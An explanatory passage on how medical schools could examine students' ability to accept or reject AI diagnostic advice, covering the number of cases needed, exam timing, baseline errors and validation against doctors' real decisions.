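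Medical schools often test practical skills in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students complete a task at each of several timed stations. *AI-Driven Objective Structured Clinical Examination Generation in Digital Health Education* describes studies in which language models wrote stations, played patients, graded answers or took the exam themselves. In *Voices of Innovation*, nursing students in the United Arab Emirates interviewed an AI patient by voice and then answered an examiner's questions about the case. None of these stations gave candidates AI advice to accept or reject, and no published study seems to have tested a station that does.

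A single station would be too short to measure the skill anyway. Suppose candidates must decide correctly in at least 60% of the cases with wrong advice. One candidate has a true long-run rate of 70% and should pass, while another has a rate of 50% and should fail. If the cases are equally difficult and independent, chance alone would produce these errors:

| Cases with wrong advice | Stronger candidate fails | Weaker candidate passes |
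|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 38% |
| 20 | 11% | 25% |
| 40 | 6% | 13% |

An exam with 40 cases of wrong advice and 40 of right advice would take about two hours and 20 minutes at 106 seconds per decision. That is practical on a computer, but not with mannequins. The cases would have to cover many diseases and kinds of error, because a student's performance on one case is a poor predictor of performance on the next. The exam would also need a separate pass mark for the cases with right advice, so that nobody could pass by rejecting everything.

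Examiners must also allow for mistakes that candidates would have made without AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When physicians could not see the AI's output, their diagnosis still matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference could be due to chance, and even if it is real, about 21 of the 29 matching errors would probably have happened anyway. An exam could distinguish errors caused by the AI from those candidates would have made anyway by asking for an answer before showing the AI's advice, or by including some cases without advice.

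Finally, a school would need to show that the exam predicts what doctors do at work. If a hospital tool gives a doctor 20 recommendations a week and 5% of them are wrong, she will see about 45 wrong ones in a working year. To test this, the hospital would have to record her decisions and find out later which recommendations were wrong, although it would miss some errors.

Researchers could compare each doctor's score on the AI-case exam with how accurately she responds to right and wrong AI advice at work. Doctors who know more medicine will probably do better both on the exam and at work, so the exam needs to predict their decisions better than an ordinary knowledge test does. If it doesn't, the school could keep its existing exam and use the AI cases for teaching.
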